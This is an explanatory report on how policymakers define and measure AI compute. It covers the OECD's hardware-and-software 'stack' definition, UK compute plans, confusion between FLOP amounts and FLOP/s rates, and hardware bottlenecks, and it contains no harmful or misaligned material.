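# Defining AI compute for policy: hardware and software stacks, and why there is no standard definition

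## What can "AI compute" mean?

AI compute is the computing resource that people use to build and run artificial intelligence systems. The phrase usually covers specialised chips, the memory and networks that serve them, and the software that directs them. Some writers also include the buildings and the electricity supply. Governments have already invested in domestic capacity, controlled exports of chips to competing countries, and subsidised access for users outside the big technology companies, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). They have done so without a common definition. In *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reported that no standard definition existed and proposed its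 own, based on "stacks" of hardware and software.

Suppose a minister asks how much AI compute the country has. One official counts the AI chips in the country's data centres. A second adds up the operations those chips could perform each second. A third reports the total number of operations domestic developers used to train models last year. A fourth lists the cloud services that firms and universities can rent, some of which run on machines abroad. The energy ministry gives a figure in megawatts. All five answers are correct, but they describe different things. Converting one into another requires extra facts, such as how fast the chips are or how long they ran.

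UK policy measures compute in several ways. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises researchers access to thousands of new AI chips, an increase in the capacity of the public AI Research Resource from 21 to 420 "AI ExaFLOPS" by 2030, rented cloud computing to complement the state's own machines, and at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centre capacity across the economy. In the roadmap's evidence annex, the UK government (2025) calls compute "essentially the computer chips used to process data", but measures national demand for it in gigawatts. The annex gives a rough conversion of 1 gigawatt to about a million high-end chips, which assumes 1,000 watts per chip and leaves no power for anything else in the building.

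The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "compute" in its main text to mean chips together with the software and infrastructure they need. A footnote gives two other meanings: the hardware alone, and the number of calculations a processor can perform, typically per second.

### Chips, clusters and the two kinds of work

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network contains a very large set of numbers called weights. To process an input, the computer multiplies it by weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. Few of the multiplications within a layer depend on one another, so AI chips are designed to do many of them at once. An ordinary central processing unit (CPU) has a few powerful cores that suit varied tasks, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed for drawing images, has thousands of simpler ones.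 The UK government compares a V100 GPU from the American company Nvidia, with 5,120 cores, to a high-end Intel CPU with 28, and puts the GPU's advantage at up to 100 times. This is less than the core counts alone would suggest because a GPU core does far less than a CPU core. Google's tensor processing units are also accelerators, but Google designed them for AI from the start.

Even here, the count depends on which devices are included. Sastry and colleagues reserve "AI chips" for high-end, data-centre-grade products aimed at AI. The OECD also treats phones and other small devices that run AI models locally as possible locations for AI compute. A national inventory might list tens of thousands of chips under the first definition, but would have to include many of the phones people carry under the second.

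One chip cannot train a leading model in any useful time. The American company Meta would have needed about 3,000 years to train its language model Llama 3.1 405B on a single Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre GPU of its day, running at a realistic speed. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips, which exchange intermediate results over a fast network. Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, and note that its chips usually sit close together because communication over distance wastes time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips. It also reports that in July 2024 the American company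 xAI became the first to reach 100,000 H100s in one installation.

How the chips connect can matter as much as how many there are. The OECD warns that ten supercomputers are not equivalent to one large machine with the same total performance, because a workload cannot run across all ten. A country with 16,000 AI chips spread across 200 universities would have plenty of capacity for teaching and small experiments, but it could not have trained Llama 3.1 405B the way Meta did.

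These machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds the model. The developer runs examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this usually takes two to four months for leading models. Inference uses the finished model to answer users' questions, with the weights fixed.

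A complete training run takes far more computation than a single answer. But the OECD observes that answering queries, known as inference, usually takes more computation over a system's lifetime, because a developer trains a model a few times and users query it constantly. In modelling for the UK government, McKinsey estimated that inference made up 16% of British compute demand in 2023 and projected that it would make up 57% to 71% in 2035, depending on the scenario. The government labels this analysis preliminary. The projected growth is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which documents that since early 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation when the model is used. An inventory that covers only training therefore misses a growing part of the compute that AI systems use.

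### A stock, a rate and an amount

Most of the confusion about "AI compute" comes from using the term for three different quantities. The first is a stock of equipment, measured as the number of chips and clusters on a given date. The second is a rate, the number of operations the equipment can perform each second. The third is an amount of work, the number of operations the equipment has performed on some task. These correspond closely to a power company's turbines, the kilowatts those turbines can deliver, and the kilowatt-hours its customers pay for.

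The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. "Floating-point" refers to how computers store numbers with a fractional part, using a decimal point that can move. A lecture slide on Netlib, an online repository of numerical software, gives the usual convention, which counts an addition or a multiplication as one operation, a division or a square root as four, and a logarithm as eight. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so the other operations hardly affect the total. Numerical analysts once counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one FLOP, but now count them as two.

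The rate of computation is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Chip makers publish a peak rate, the highest a chip could reach in theory. Real workloads fall short of this peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for training language models.

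They also give the formula that joins the three quantities:

amount of work = number of chips × peak rate per chip × running time × utilisation

A cluster of 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (close to the figure for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers), has a combined peak of 10^18 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10^17 operations each second. Over thirty days, or 2,592,000 seconds, that comes to about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

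The stock in this example is 1,000 chips, the rate is 10^18 FLOP/s at peak, and the amount is 10^24 FLOP. Only the amount depends on what the owner did with the machines during the month. Had they stood idle, the stock and the peak rate would be the same and the amount would be zero. Changing one input at a time shows how loosely the quantities hang together:

| Chips | Combined peak (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Days | Work done (FLOP) |
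|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 40% | 30 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 20% | 30 | 5.2 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 60% | 30 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 40% | 3 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 40% | 289 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

A cluster ten times as large does the same work in three days. The small cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in 289 days, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. A regulator therefore cannot determine from a chip count alone whether anyone has trained a model of a given size, and a planner who knows a model's training total cannot work out how many chips its developer owns.

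The formula also works reasonably well on a real case. Erben and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the size of the model and its training data, without reference to the hardware. At 40% utilisation, Meta's 16,384 chips would need about 67 days to do that much work, which is within the usual two to four months.

### How official texts mix the units

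In its executive summary, the OECD describes how much the computation needed to train a modern model has grown. It measures this computation as a "number of mathematical operations", which is an amount, but gives the unit in brackets as floating-point operations per second, which is a rate. The same mistake appears in the French summary, and the chapter on trends also gives training requirements in operations per second.

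The error looks more like a slip than a misunderstanding. An endnote to the same passage correctly quotes OpenAI on the "amount of compute" in the largest training runs, which had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, and a later chapter correctly uses FLOPS as a measure of how fast a computer works. The error doesn't affect the growth factor, which is a ratio of two amounts and has no unit.

But the error would mislead anyone who relied on the unit. A reader who took Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 for a rate would conclude that Meta needed 38 billion H100s. The growth figure can also be misread, though less obviously. Training runs have become longer, as Erben and colleagues note, and a longer run does more work on the same machine. The speed of the largest training clusters may therefore have grown less than the work done on them, and a government that planned to enlarge its supercomputers in step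 with the OpenAI figure would be using the wrong growth rate.

The British annex has a similar problem, using "exaFLOPs" in two senses a few pages apart. The UK government first counts 165 models released in 2024 above a training threshold of 100,000 "exaFLOPs". "Exa" means 10^18, so the threshold is a total of 10^23 operations. Later it projects that private-sector demand in 2030 will reach 6.1 gigawatts, "or 12,000 exaFLOPs". This second figure only makes sense as a rate, in operations per second, because as a total it would be about an eighth of the computation needed to train one model at the threshold.

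The second figure has to be a rate, because 12,000 exaFLOP/s spread over 6.1 gigawatts is roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s per 1,000 watts, a plausible speed for one modern GPU. Machines with that combined peak could in theory perform 10^23 operations in a little over eight seconds.

Much of the confusion between amounts and rates of compute comes from the abbreviation. "FLOPs" can be the plural of FLOP or a careless spelling of FLOPS, where the final letter stands for "second". The UK government's roadmap uses "ExaFLOPS", "ExaFLOPs" and "exaFLOP" within a few lines, and an explanatory box makes clear that all three mean a rate. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"* proposes writing FLOP for the amount and FLOP/s for the rate.

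People who replied to the post disagreed about how serious the problem was. One commenter guessed that the abbreviation adds only a little to confusion that is already small, and noted that people will keep saying "flops" aloud. Another, who had published measurements of training compute, reported that readers often mistook them for a measure of performance. This commenter suspected that many readers did not understand which quantity they were looking at. The British annex supports the second view. Clearer spelling would have helped, but readers also need to be told whether the number describes a machine's speed or the total computation a job uses.

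Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is attractive as a policy tool partly because it can be easily measured, reported and verified. That is fair once someone has chosen which quantity to measure, and the right choice depends on the purpose. A ministry planning investment needs to know what equipment a budget will buy and how many calculations per second it will deliver, as when the UK government set aside over £1 billion to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold. The OECD wants each government to learn how much AI compute it has, how much it needs and how it compares with others, which requires a measure that every statistical office can collect in the same way. Regulators of models need to know how much computation went into a model, whoever owned the chips. Export control officials need a property of the chip itself that they can check before it leaves the country and before anyone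 has run anything on it. People choosing sites for data centres need a figure in megawatts, because the site must have a large enough power supply. The UK government, for example, wants each of its AI Growth Zones to be able to serve at least 500 megawatts of demand by 2030.

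## Why did the OECD define AI compute as a stack of hardware and software?

The OECD wanted a definition because governments were spending money on AI infrastructure without knowing how much they already had. In January 2021 VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the organisation was setting up a task force on the subject under Keith Strier, a vice president of Nvidia. Strier said a prime minister or president would want to know how much AI infrastructure the country has, how it compares with other countries, and whether it is enough. Karine Perset of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory said nothing existed to help member countries find out, so some were making large investments that were not necessarily well informed. Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI who was joining the task force, compared compute to electricity and oil, which would be hard to make policy about if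 nobody measured them.

The task force hoped to have a first framework by that autumn and, if possible, a single metric that economists could compare with figures such as income per head. It planned to start with data centres and supercomputers owned by government agencies, then add state-owned AI clouds. The count would exclude military computing, edge devices (phones, sensors and other equipment outside data centres) and the public cloud services of companies such as Amazon.

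The blueprint the OECD published in February 2023 no longer included the single metric, but it kept the three questions: how much AI compute a country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with others. A definition for this purpose has to cover whatever lets a country run AI, leave out ordinary office computing, and be clear to officials with no training in data science.

### Why a stack?

The technical reason is that no single component can run an AI workload alone. A processor needs memory to supply it with data, storage to hold the training data, a network to link it to other processors, and software to control all of these components. The OECD expert group that wrote the definition called these layers a stack and considered efficient interaction between hardware and software crucial. A government that counts only its processors can therefore overstate its AI compute.

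The OECD also had a political reason for this definition. In *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, the 2021 overview note for the project, Strier observed that AI policy had focused on data and algorithms and partly overlooked the underlying equipment. *Measuring compute capacity*, an OECD blog post from the same period, suggested that this happened because cloud providers were widespread and many officials mistakenly believed that AI compute was a commodity, as easy to buy as conventional IT.

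In *Computing to win*, a 2021 Atlantic Council article, Strier and the economist Saurabh Mishra surveyed 40 national AI plans to measure the neglect of compute. They found that the average plan had 23,202 words, of which 269, or 1.2%, dealt with compute. This is decent evidence that the people writing AI strategies were not thinking about compute, but weaker evidence that countries were short of equipment, because some governments plan their supercomputers in other documents. South Korea, for example, announced a separate ten-year strategy for high-performance computing in May 2021.

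Existing statistics were not enough to tell whether there was a shortage of AI compute. The OECD found that national initiatives concentrated on general-purpose compute, which may run weather models or payrolls as easily as AI, and the Top500 ranking of supercomputers does not list AI capacity separately either. Total figures can be much larger than AI-specific ones. The blueprint cites a Google study in which machine learning consistently took less than 15% of the company's energy use from 2019 to 2021, so using Google's total energy use as a proxy for its AI work would have overstated that work more than sixfold. Similarly, a country can have plenty of servers but few that can train a modern model, and a count of all its servers would not reveal the shortage.

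### Eight meetings and a survey

Work on the wording ran from April 2021 to April 2022. The task force, which became the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, held eight meetings, interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a public survey. The definition first appeared in the OECD's *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* in November 2022, three months before the blueprint. Both reports use the same definition and a nearly identical box explaining it.

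The survey, in March and April 2022, drew 118 respondents. In the body of the blueprint the OECD calls these complete responses, but the annex shows that many people skipped questions:

| Question | Number who answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does your organisation measure how much AI compute it has? | 78 | Yes 27%, somewhat 22%, no 31%, don't know 20% |
| Does it have challenges accessing enough? | 77 | Yes 52%, no 30%, don't know 18% |
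| What are the top barriers to access? | 108 | Cost 44%, expertise 20%, availability 13%, suitability 5% |
| What share of annual costs goes on AI compute? | 77 | Don't know 37%, none 5%, 10–40% of costs 26%, half or more 3% |

The percentages on measurement represent about 21 people who had metrics in place and 24 who had none. The OECD aimed the survey at people who knew something about AI compute, and 64% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 250 employees. About a quarter were in the United States and 2% were in Africa. Ministers can't draw conclusions about a particular country from these figures, but the figures do support the claim that even specialists in large organisations often had no measure of their own AI compute. Firms with less expertise were probably no better off.

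The question about measurement also did not specify what was being measured, so one organisation that answered yes might have counted its chips while another tracked its cloud bill.

According to the OECD's environmental report, the definition is based on the meetings, the interviews and the survey responses. The survey probably contributed little, because none of its results in the blueprint concern what the term means and Strier had already written the central phrase in 2021.

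### How the wording changed

In the overview note, Strier described AI compute as "a specialized stack of hardware and software". He listed its parts as processors or chips, servers, storage, software and networking, "all designed to support AI-specific workloads ...".

The OECD's definition of 2023 dropped the list of parts. AI computing resources now "include one or more stacks of hardware and software", and people use these stacks "to support specialised AI workloads and applications in an efficient manner". The versions in between show how the sentence moved:

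| Version | The stack | Its link to AI | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strier's overview note | One, "specialized" | "Designed" to support AI workloads | Not mentioned |
| Atlantic Council article | One, "specialized" | "Optimized" for AI | Implied |
| OECD blog post | One, "specialised" | "Engineered" to support AI workloads | Not mentioned |
| OECD blueprint | "One or more" | "Used" to support "specialised" AI workloads | "In an efficient manner" |

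The phrase "one or more" makes sense for a national inventory because a country has many stacks, such as those in university clusters, commercial data centres and thousands of workstations, each with its own mix of hardware and software.

Two smaller edits matter more. The 2023 wording replaced "designed" with "used" and applied "specialised" to the workload instead of the equipment. A machine counts under the 2021 wording if it was built for AI, and under the 2023 wording if it is used for AI and does the job efficiently. An ordinary server that runs a small language model overnight therefore fails the 2021 wording but may meet the 2023 one. A hall of AI chips that has been switched entirely to weather forecasting meets the 2021 wording, but the 2023 wording, read literally, excludes it while it is used that way.

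### What the definition is meant to cover

The group explained its definition through four properties. First, AI compute consists of stacks, which include storage, memory and networking infrastructure. Second, these stacks are specialised for AI, with GPUs as the group's example. Third, requirements vary with the application, the system's size and the stage of its life cycle, so AI compute ranges from data-science laptops to large clusters and the biggest cloud providers. Fourth, AI compute supports AI work efficiently, for example by saving time or energy, which the OECD says distinguishes it from general-purpose compute.

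The definition describes the workloads as specialised, but its explanation describes the stacks that way, which is closer to Strier's note. An official who used only the definition would therefore count more machines than one who used the explanation.

The OECD also lists three places where people use AI compute: data centres, where an organisation uses the hardware directly; the cloud, where users rent it as a service; and the edge, where devices such as phones run a trained model locally. The list mixes location with access, since a cloud, as Strier's note explains, is a service built around a data centre. A statistical office that added "data centre" and "cloud" capacity together would count the same chips twice.

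In 2021 the task force planned to leave out two of these places, public cloud and edge devices. Strier's note suggested that the OECD could at least record how far governments relied on public cloud. It still put off measuring edge devices, on the grounds that nobody could practically measure trillions of them. It also repeated a prediction that 80% of the world's AI compute would move to the edge within a few years. If the prediction had come true, an inventory of data centres would have covered only a fifth of the total.

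The blueprint separates three terms that people often use interchangeably:

- "Compute" is general-purpose computing, whether or not anyone built it for AI.
- "AI compute" is the hardware and software infrastructure that supports AI workloads, including the stacks.
- "National AI compute capacity" is the totality of resources that a country can use to develop and use AI for its policy goals.

The OECD tells governments to ask how much of their general-purpose compute "can be used for AI". This suggests that national AI compute capacity includes machines that are not themselves AI compute. A university's climate-modelling servers, unlike a rack of GPUs, are not AI compute, but they count towards national capacity if they could run AI programs when needed. A country can therefore have more national AI compute capacity than AI compute, which is confusing because the document is meant to help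 officials measure what they have.

It is also unclear whether capacity includes people. The OECD's 2022 report allowed it to include the talent and skills that make equipment effective. The blueprint puts skills under a separate heading, "effectiveness", next to "capacity" and "resilience", a scheme Strier and Mishra had proposed in their Atlantic Council article. This separates skills from capacity more clearly, although "totality of resources" could still cover a country's engineers.

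### What do "specialised" and "efficient" exclude?

A rack of GPUs running a language model is certainly AI compute under the OECD's definition, and an ordinary office computer probably is not. The definition is much less useful for classifying systems that fall between these two.

CPUs are the most important case. One large cloud provider, unnamed for commercial confidentiality, estimated that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI. About 60% of that AI spending went on platforms with accelerators such as GPUs, and about 40% on platforms based on CPUs. The CPU platforms are excluded if "specialised" refers to the equipment, as the explanation suggests, but included if it refers to the workload. For customers who spent $100 million on computing for AI, the inventory would therefore record about $60 million under the first reading and $100 million under the second.

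This is one company's estimate from before the chatbot boom, and it measures spending rather than operations. The gap in operations would be smaller, because accelerators do far more AI work than CPUs for the same money. The share of CPUs has probably also changed since then. But a national statistical office would still have to choose between the two readings before it counted anything, and neither is obviously wrong.

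Laptops and phones raise the same difficulty. The OECD counts data-science laptops as AI compute and argues that they can widen access for students and junior researchers. But it also acknowledges in the blueprint that edge devices are often not specialised for AI and might be less efficient than central facilities. Many devices on the OECD's list therefore fail both its tests, at least if "specialised" describes equipment.

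The group mentions execution time and energy use as aspects of "efficient" but sets no threshold for either and doesn't name a machine to compare against. Efficiency also depends on the job. A CPU server would be far too slow to train a large language model, but it may be a sensible choice for running a small model that sorts a few hundred emails a day. The same server would therefore count as AI compute or general-purpose compute depending on how it is used.

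Whether a chip counts as efficient also depends on the date. One that was efficient when a university bought it looks wasteful beside a chip made five years later. The OECD suggests that governments ask what share of their AI compute could become outdated or obsolete, which implies that ageing equipment stays in the inventory for some time. Each country decides how long, so two countries with identical machines could report different totals because one removes them from its statistics sooner.

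Because the OECD used the verb "include", AI compute could also cover things the definition does not mention, such as buildings. The OECD's 2022 report has a separate term, "AI compute infrastructure", for physical systems such as hardware and data centres. That suggests the group saw the building as housing the stack rather than as part of it, though the definition does not state this.

### Where does the software layer stop?

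There is a strong case for counting the software closest to the hardware, because an AI chip is useless without drivers, which let the rest of the computer operate it, and compilers, which translate programs into instructions it can carry out. Above these are libraries of ready-made mathematical operations, frameworks in which developers write their models, and tools that share a cluster among its users. The model and the application that people see are above those. The OECD's definition does not specify which of these layers count, and none of the components that the explanatory box names as parts of a stack is software.

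The OECD defined AI compute as a stack partly because it treats compute as one of three inputs to AI, alongside algorithms and data. If algorithms are a separate input, they should lie outside the stack. But the blueprint's section on sustainability calls for efficiency gains in "compute hardware and software, including algorithms", which seems to put them inside.

Whether the stack includes algorithms affects how much AI compute a country is counted as having, which would matter a great deal to a country that imports chips. The blueprint cites researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the start-up MosaicML who were training neural networks up to seven times faster by configuring the algorithms to learn more efficiently. If every developer in a country adopted such a method, its AI compute would grow up to sevenfold under a definition that includes algorithms, without the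 purchase of any chips. Under a definition that excludes them, its AI compute would stay the same, and its developers would just be using it better.

The OECD's definition includes software, but its annex of possible indicators covers processors, memory, power consumption and data centres, with no inventory of software. Software affects the figures only indirectly, such as through benchmark scores, because a well-tuned system finishes a test faster. Omitting an inventory makes some sense, since much AI software is free to download almost anywhere and a list of it would do little to distinguish one country from another. But the omission leaves governments with a definition that includes a component they can hardly measure separately from hardware.

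### A working definition

The OECD called its description of AI compute a "working definition" that "might be further refined". It had collected other organisations' definitions of compute, cloud computing and related terms in an annex and found no standard definition of AI compute, but concluded that technical experts understood its core elements. The OECD wanted wording that engineers and officials could share.

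The group wanted its recommendations to remain useful as processors, memory and networks improved, and even to allow for quantum computing. A vague definition helps with this. One that named the GPU and set a minimum speed would have been easier to apply in 2023 but would have needed regular revision since. However, a vague definition leaves somebody else to set the thresholds. If each country sets its own, the answers to the OECD's third question, how countries compare, will be unreliable.

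The OECD acknowledged other limits. Standardised data on AI compute were scarce. A few companies dominated the market, and some treated figures on supply and customers as commercial secrets. The blueprint mainly covers machine learning and gives little attention to symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and has needed less computing. It also leaves out the computing used to clean and prepare training data. This omission affects what the blueprint measures, because preparing data is a necessary part of building a model and uses some of the same machines.

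The OECD later changed the wording. *The geography of AI compute*, a post introducing its 2025 estimates of public cloud capacity, defines AI compute as "the specialised hardware and software stacks required to train and run AI models". This version drops "efficient" and again uses "specialised" to describe the equipment, as the 2021 wording did. It is easier to apply to data centres full of accelerators, which suits a count of cloud regions, but it is a worse fit for the laptops and workstations that the blueprint deliberately included. "Required" also raises a new problem, because developers can often choose between several kinds of equipment, so no single kind is strictly required.

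### Did Nvidia's role shape the definition?

An executive of a company that sells AI chips led an exercise that encouraged governments to count their AI chips and ask whether they had enough. *Computation as a National Resource*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out the conflict of interest when the project began. Governments like to improve their standard metrics, such as gross domestic product, and companies that sell processing power gain if governments buy more of it to improve a compute metric. The item still welcomed the prospect of governments doing so, provided that AI researchers ended up with more resources.

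Like Nvidia, most of the task force's planned members had a commercial interest in its work. VentureBeat reported that the task force was taking shape through conversations with hardware providers such as AMD, Intel, Microsoft and TSMC. Global Government Forum's *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI* (2021) listed the planned members as hardware makers, cloud providers, academics, data centre operators and consulting firms.

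The group that finished the work was broader. The OECD's February 2023 membership list has 61 names: 25 people representing 14 countries, 16 from business, 12 from civil society and academia, and eight from the OECD itself. At least nine of the business members worked for companies that sell chips, servers or cloud computing, including two at Nvidia. Strier shared the chair with a British official and with Clark, who had by then co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, a buyer of compute. Celine Caira of the OECD led the drafting, with a contribution from Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy approved the text in December 2022.

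This only partly answers the objection, because the central phrase, "a specialized stack of hardware and software", predates the task force. It appears in an overview note that bears only Strier's name and describes the task force as "forthcoming". The idea of a stack suits Nvidia, which sells chips, networking equipment and software together. Strier and Mishra's argument in their Atlantic Council article, that AI is not the same as IT and needs its own plan, also suits Nvidia.

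On the other hand, the later edits mostly widened the definition. Someone writing a definition to sell accelerators would have had little reason to include laptops and machines not designed for AI. The stack also has a sound technical basis, whoever proposed it, because its parts depend on one another. There is little sign that Nvidia's interests distorted the wording. The definition doesn't answer the OECD's second question, how much AI compute a country needs. Nvidia's interests could have more influence there, since a supplier's estimate of its customers' needs deserves more suspicion than its description of a server.

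## Why is there no single unit of AI compute?

In its 2023 blueprint, the OECD concluded that it had not been possible to define an "all-encompassing unit of AI compute" because the subject is so complex. Complexity alone is a weak explanation, since national economies are far more complicated than computers and statisticians still measure each one with a single figure, gross domestic product.

The deeper difficulty is that AI systems rank differently on different jobs. A chip has to calculate, fetch data from memory and exchange data with other chips. If these activities overlap perfectly, the slowest sets the pace:

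running time = the largest of (operations ÷ arithmetic rate), (bytes fetched ÷ memory speed) and (bytes exchanged ÷ link speed)

Suppose system A calculates twice as fast as system B, but B fetches data from memory twice as fast as A. A will be faster on a job that needs a lot of arithmetic per byte of data, and B will be faster on a job that needs little. Any single unit will rate one system higher or both the same, so it will be misleading for at least one of these jobs.

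This matters more because the parts of a computer improve at different rates, so a newer system is not better at everything by the same factor. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that arithmetic performance doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and speed doubled only about every four. At those rates, arithmetic performance grows about elevenfold in eight years, and memory capacity and speed grow about fourfold.

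### How each layer can hold up the others

The arithmetic units are at the bottom of the stack. Nvidia's chips have special ones, called Tensor Cores, that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. An H100 is made up of many identical units called streaming multiprocessors. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia engineers, reports that each one can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle on its Tensor Cores, but only 256 32-bit operations on its ordinary cores. Any work that isn't block multiplication therefore runs far below the advertised speed. The blocks also have fixed sizes, so the chip fills any gaps with zeros and multiplies those too. In the study's tests, this padding added 2–3% to the work for large, well-aligned problems, and sometimes more than 50% for small ones.

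A chip's memory limits both the size of the model it can hold and how fast its arithmetic units receive the model's weights. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 100 gigabytes. It fits on one Nvidia H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, but not on one H100, which has 80, although the two chips calculate equally fast.

A model too large for one chip has to be split across several, and then the links between chips matter. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains that a standard server joins eight GPUs with fast links, and that larger groups depend on a slower network. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs with fast links. Epoch AI estimates that this gives each chip about 1.9 times the inference capacity of a chip of the same generation in a group of eight, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput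 Is the Fix* (2026). A small part of that gap may come from the chips themselves, because Epoch AI also rates the rack version about 10% higher for arithmetic.

The rack has no such advantage in another test. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page on inference performance in data centres, lists results from the industry benchmark MLPerf. On the model DeepSeek R1, 288 rack-mounted GB300s each produced about 8,660 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and eight B300s in an ordinary server each produced about 8,790. Epoch's estimate assumes AI agents working with very long texts, which strain memory and links much more.

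Storage can also be the bottleneck. An agent works through a task in many steps and rereads its earlier context at each one. When the chip's memory fills up, the system discards some of that context and recomputes it later. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested this on one server with eight B300s, running 512 coding sessions at a time for eight hours per configuration. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding a shared storage layer for the context raised output per GPU-hour 3.7 times. The share of successful requests that began receiving an answer within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells this kind of storage and chose a workload that needs it, so 3.7 is probably near the top of the range of gains.

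Makers calculate a chip's peak performance at its maximum clock speed, but the chip slows down when it gets too hot or draws too much power. At 80% of its maximum clock speed, it can reach at most 80% of its peak performance. The electricity supply also limits how many chips an operator can run. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports Nvidia's claim that its Vera Rubin chips perform 2.5 to 3.7 times as well as the GB300, but they draw 2,300 watts each instead of 1,400. In a building already using all its available power, replacing the older chips would multiply total performance by only about 1.5 to 2.3.

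Developers can't use a chip's feature until drivers, compilers and libraries support it. Nvidia's GB200, for example, can calculate with 4-bit numbers. When Pedersen and colleagues tested this, the popular framework PyTorch did not yet fully support matrix multiplication in Nvidia's 4-bit format, so they had to use an internal program. An outside developer with only PyTorch would have had trouble reaching the chip's advertised speed.

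Scheduling software then decides which chips work on which job, which can change how fast the job runs without changing the number of GPUs a national inventory would count. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assigning machines at random on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower, because the data has to cross congested parts of the network.

### Training and inference run into different limits

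In training, the computer processes many tokens at once and uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) therefore treats large-scale language model training as typically "compute-bound", meaning that arithmetic limits its speed.

Larger clusters spend a larger share of their time on coordination. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives an overhead of 10–15% for sharing weights and results among 64 GPUs. If engineers also split the model into four stages that work like an assembly line, the chips are idle for another 15–25% of the time while the line fills and empties.

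Inference has two phases. The system first reads the user's prompt. This phase resembles training because the system can process all the tokens together. The system then writes the answer one token at a time, going through the model's weights again for each token.

When a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each runs on one H100 for one user, each new token takes about 140 billion operations, which the chip could do in 0.07 milliseconds at its peak 8-bit rate. But fetching the 70 gigabytes of weights from memory, at 3.35 terabytes per second, takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would make almost no difference to the user.

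Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each pass through the weights produces a token for each of them. In this example, it would take about 300 simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic units busy. However, each conversation's context also has to be in memory, and the weights leave only 10 gigabytes free on an H100. An H200 would have 71 gigabytes free. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes another approach, in which Nvidia assigns the two phases of inference to separate groups of GPUs. The same accelerators can then do more useful work with no change in their peak rates.

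Serving more users at once also slows the responses to each of them. Nexithon Technologies reports November 2026 results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. With five simultaneous requests, it produced 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 for each user, and 90% of requests got their first token within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second in total, but only 32 for each user, and the wait for a first token rose to 9.2 seconds. The measured capacity of the same kind of machine therefore varied sixtyfold, depending on how much delay users would accept.

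### One chip, several peak rates

Even the arithmetic rate is not a single number. Computers can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they need smaller circuits and take up less memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. Nvidia publishes these peak rates for the H100, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s):

| Number format | Peak rate |
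|---|---|
| 64-bit, on Tensor Cores | 67 |
| 32-bit, on ordinary cores | 67 |
| 16-bit, on Tensor Cores | 989 |
| 8-bit, on Tensor Cores | 1,979 |
| 8-bit, with half the weights set to zero | 3,958 |

The last row assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the developer sets two of every four weights to zero and the chip skips them. Few models use it, but it doubles the headline figure.

An official who multiplies the number of H100s in the country by the chip's peak rate could get totals that differ by a factor of 59, depending on which of the manufacturer's peak rates they use. US export controls partly correct for this by multiplying a chip's rate by the bit length of the operation.

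The right number format depends on the task. Climate models often need 64 bits, while developers train language models mainly at 16 bits, sometimes at 8, and can often run the finished model at 8 or 4. A country that replaced its older supercomputers with AI chips might therefore gain a lot of computing capacity for AI but very little for weather forecasting.

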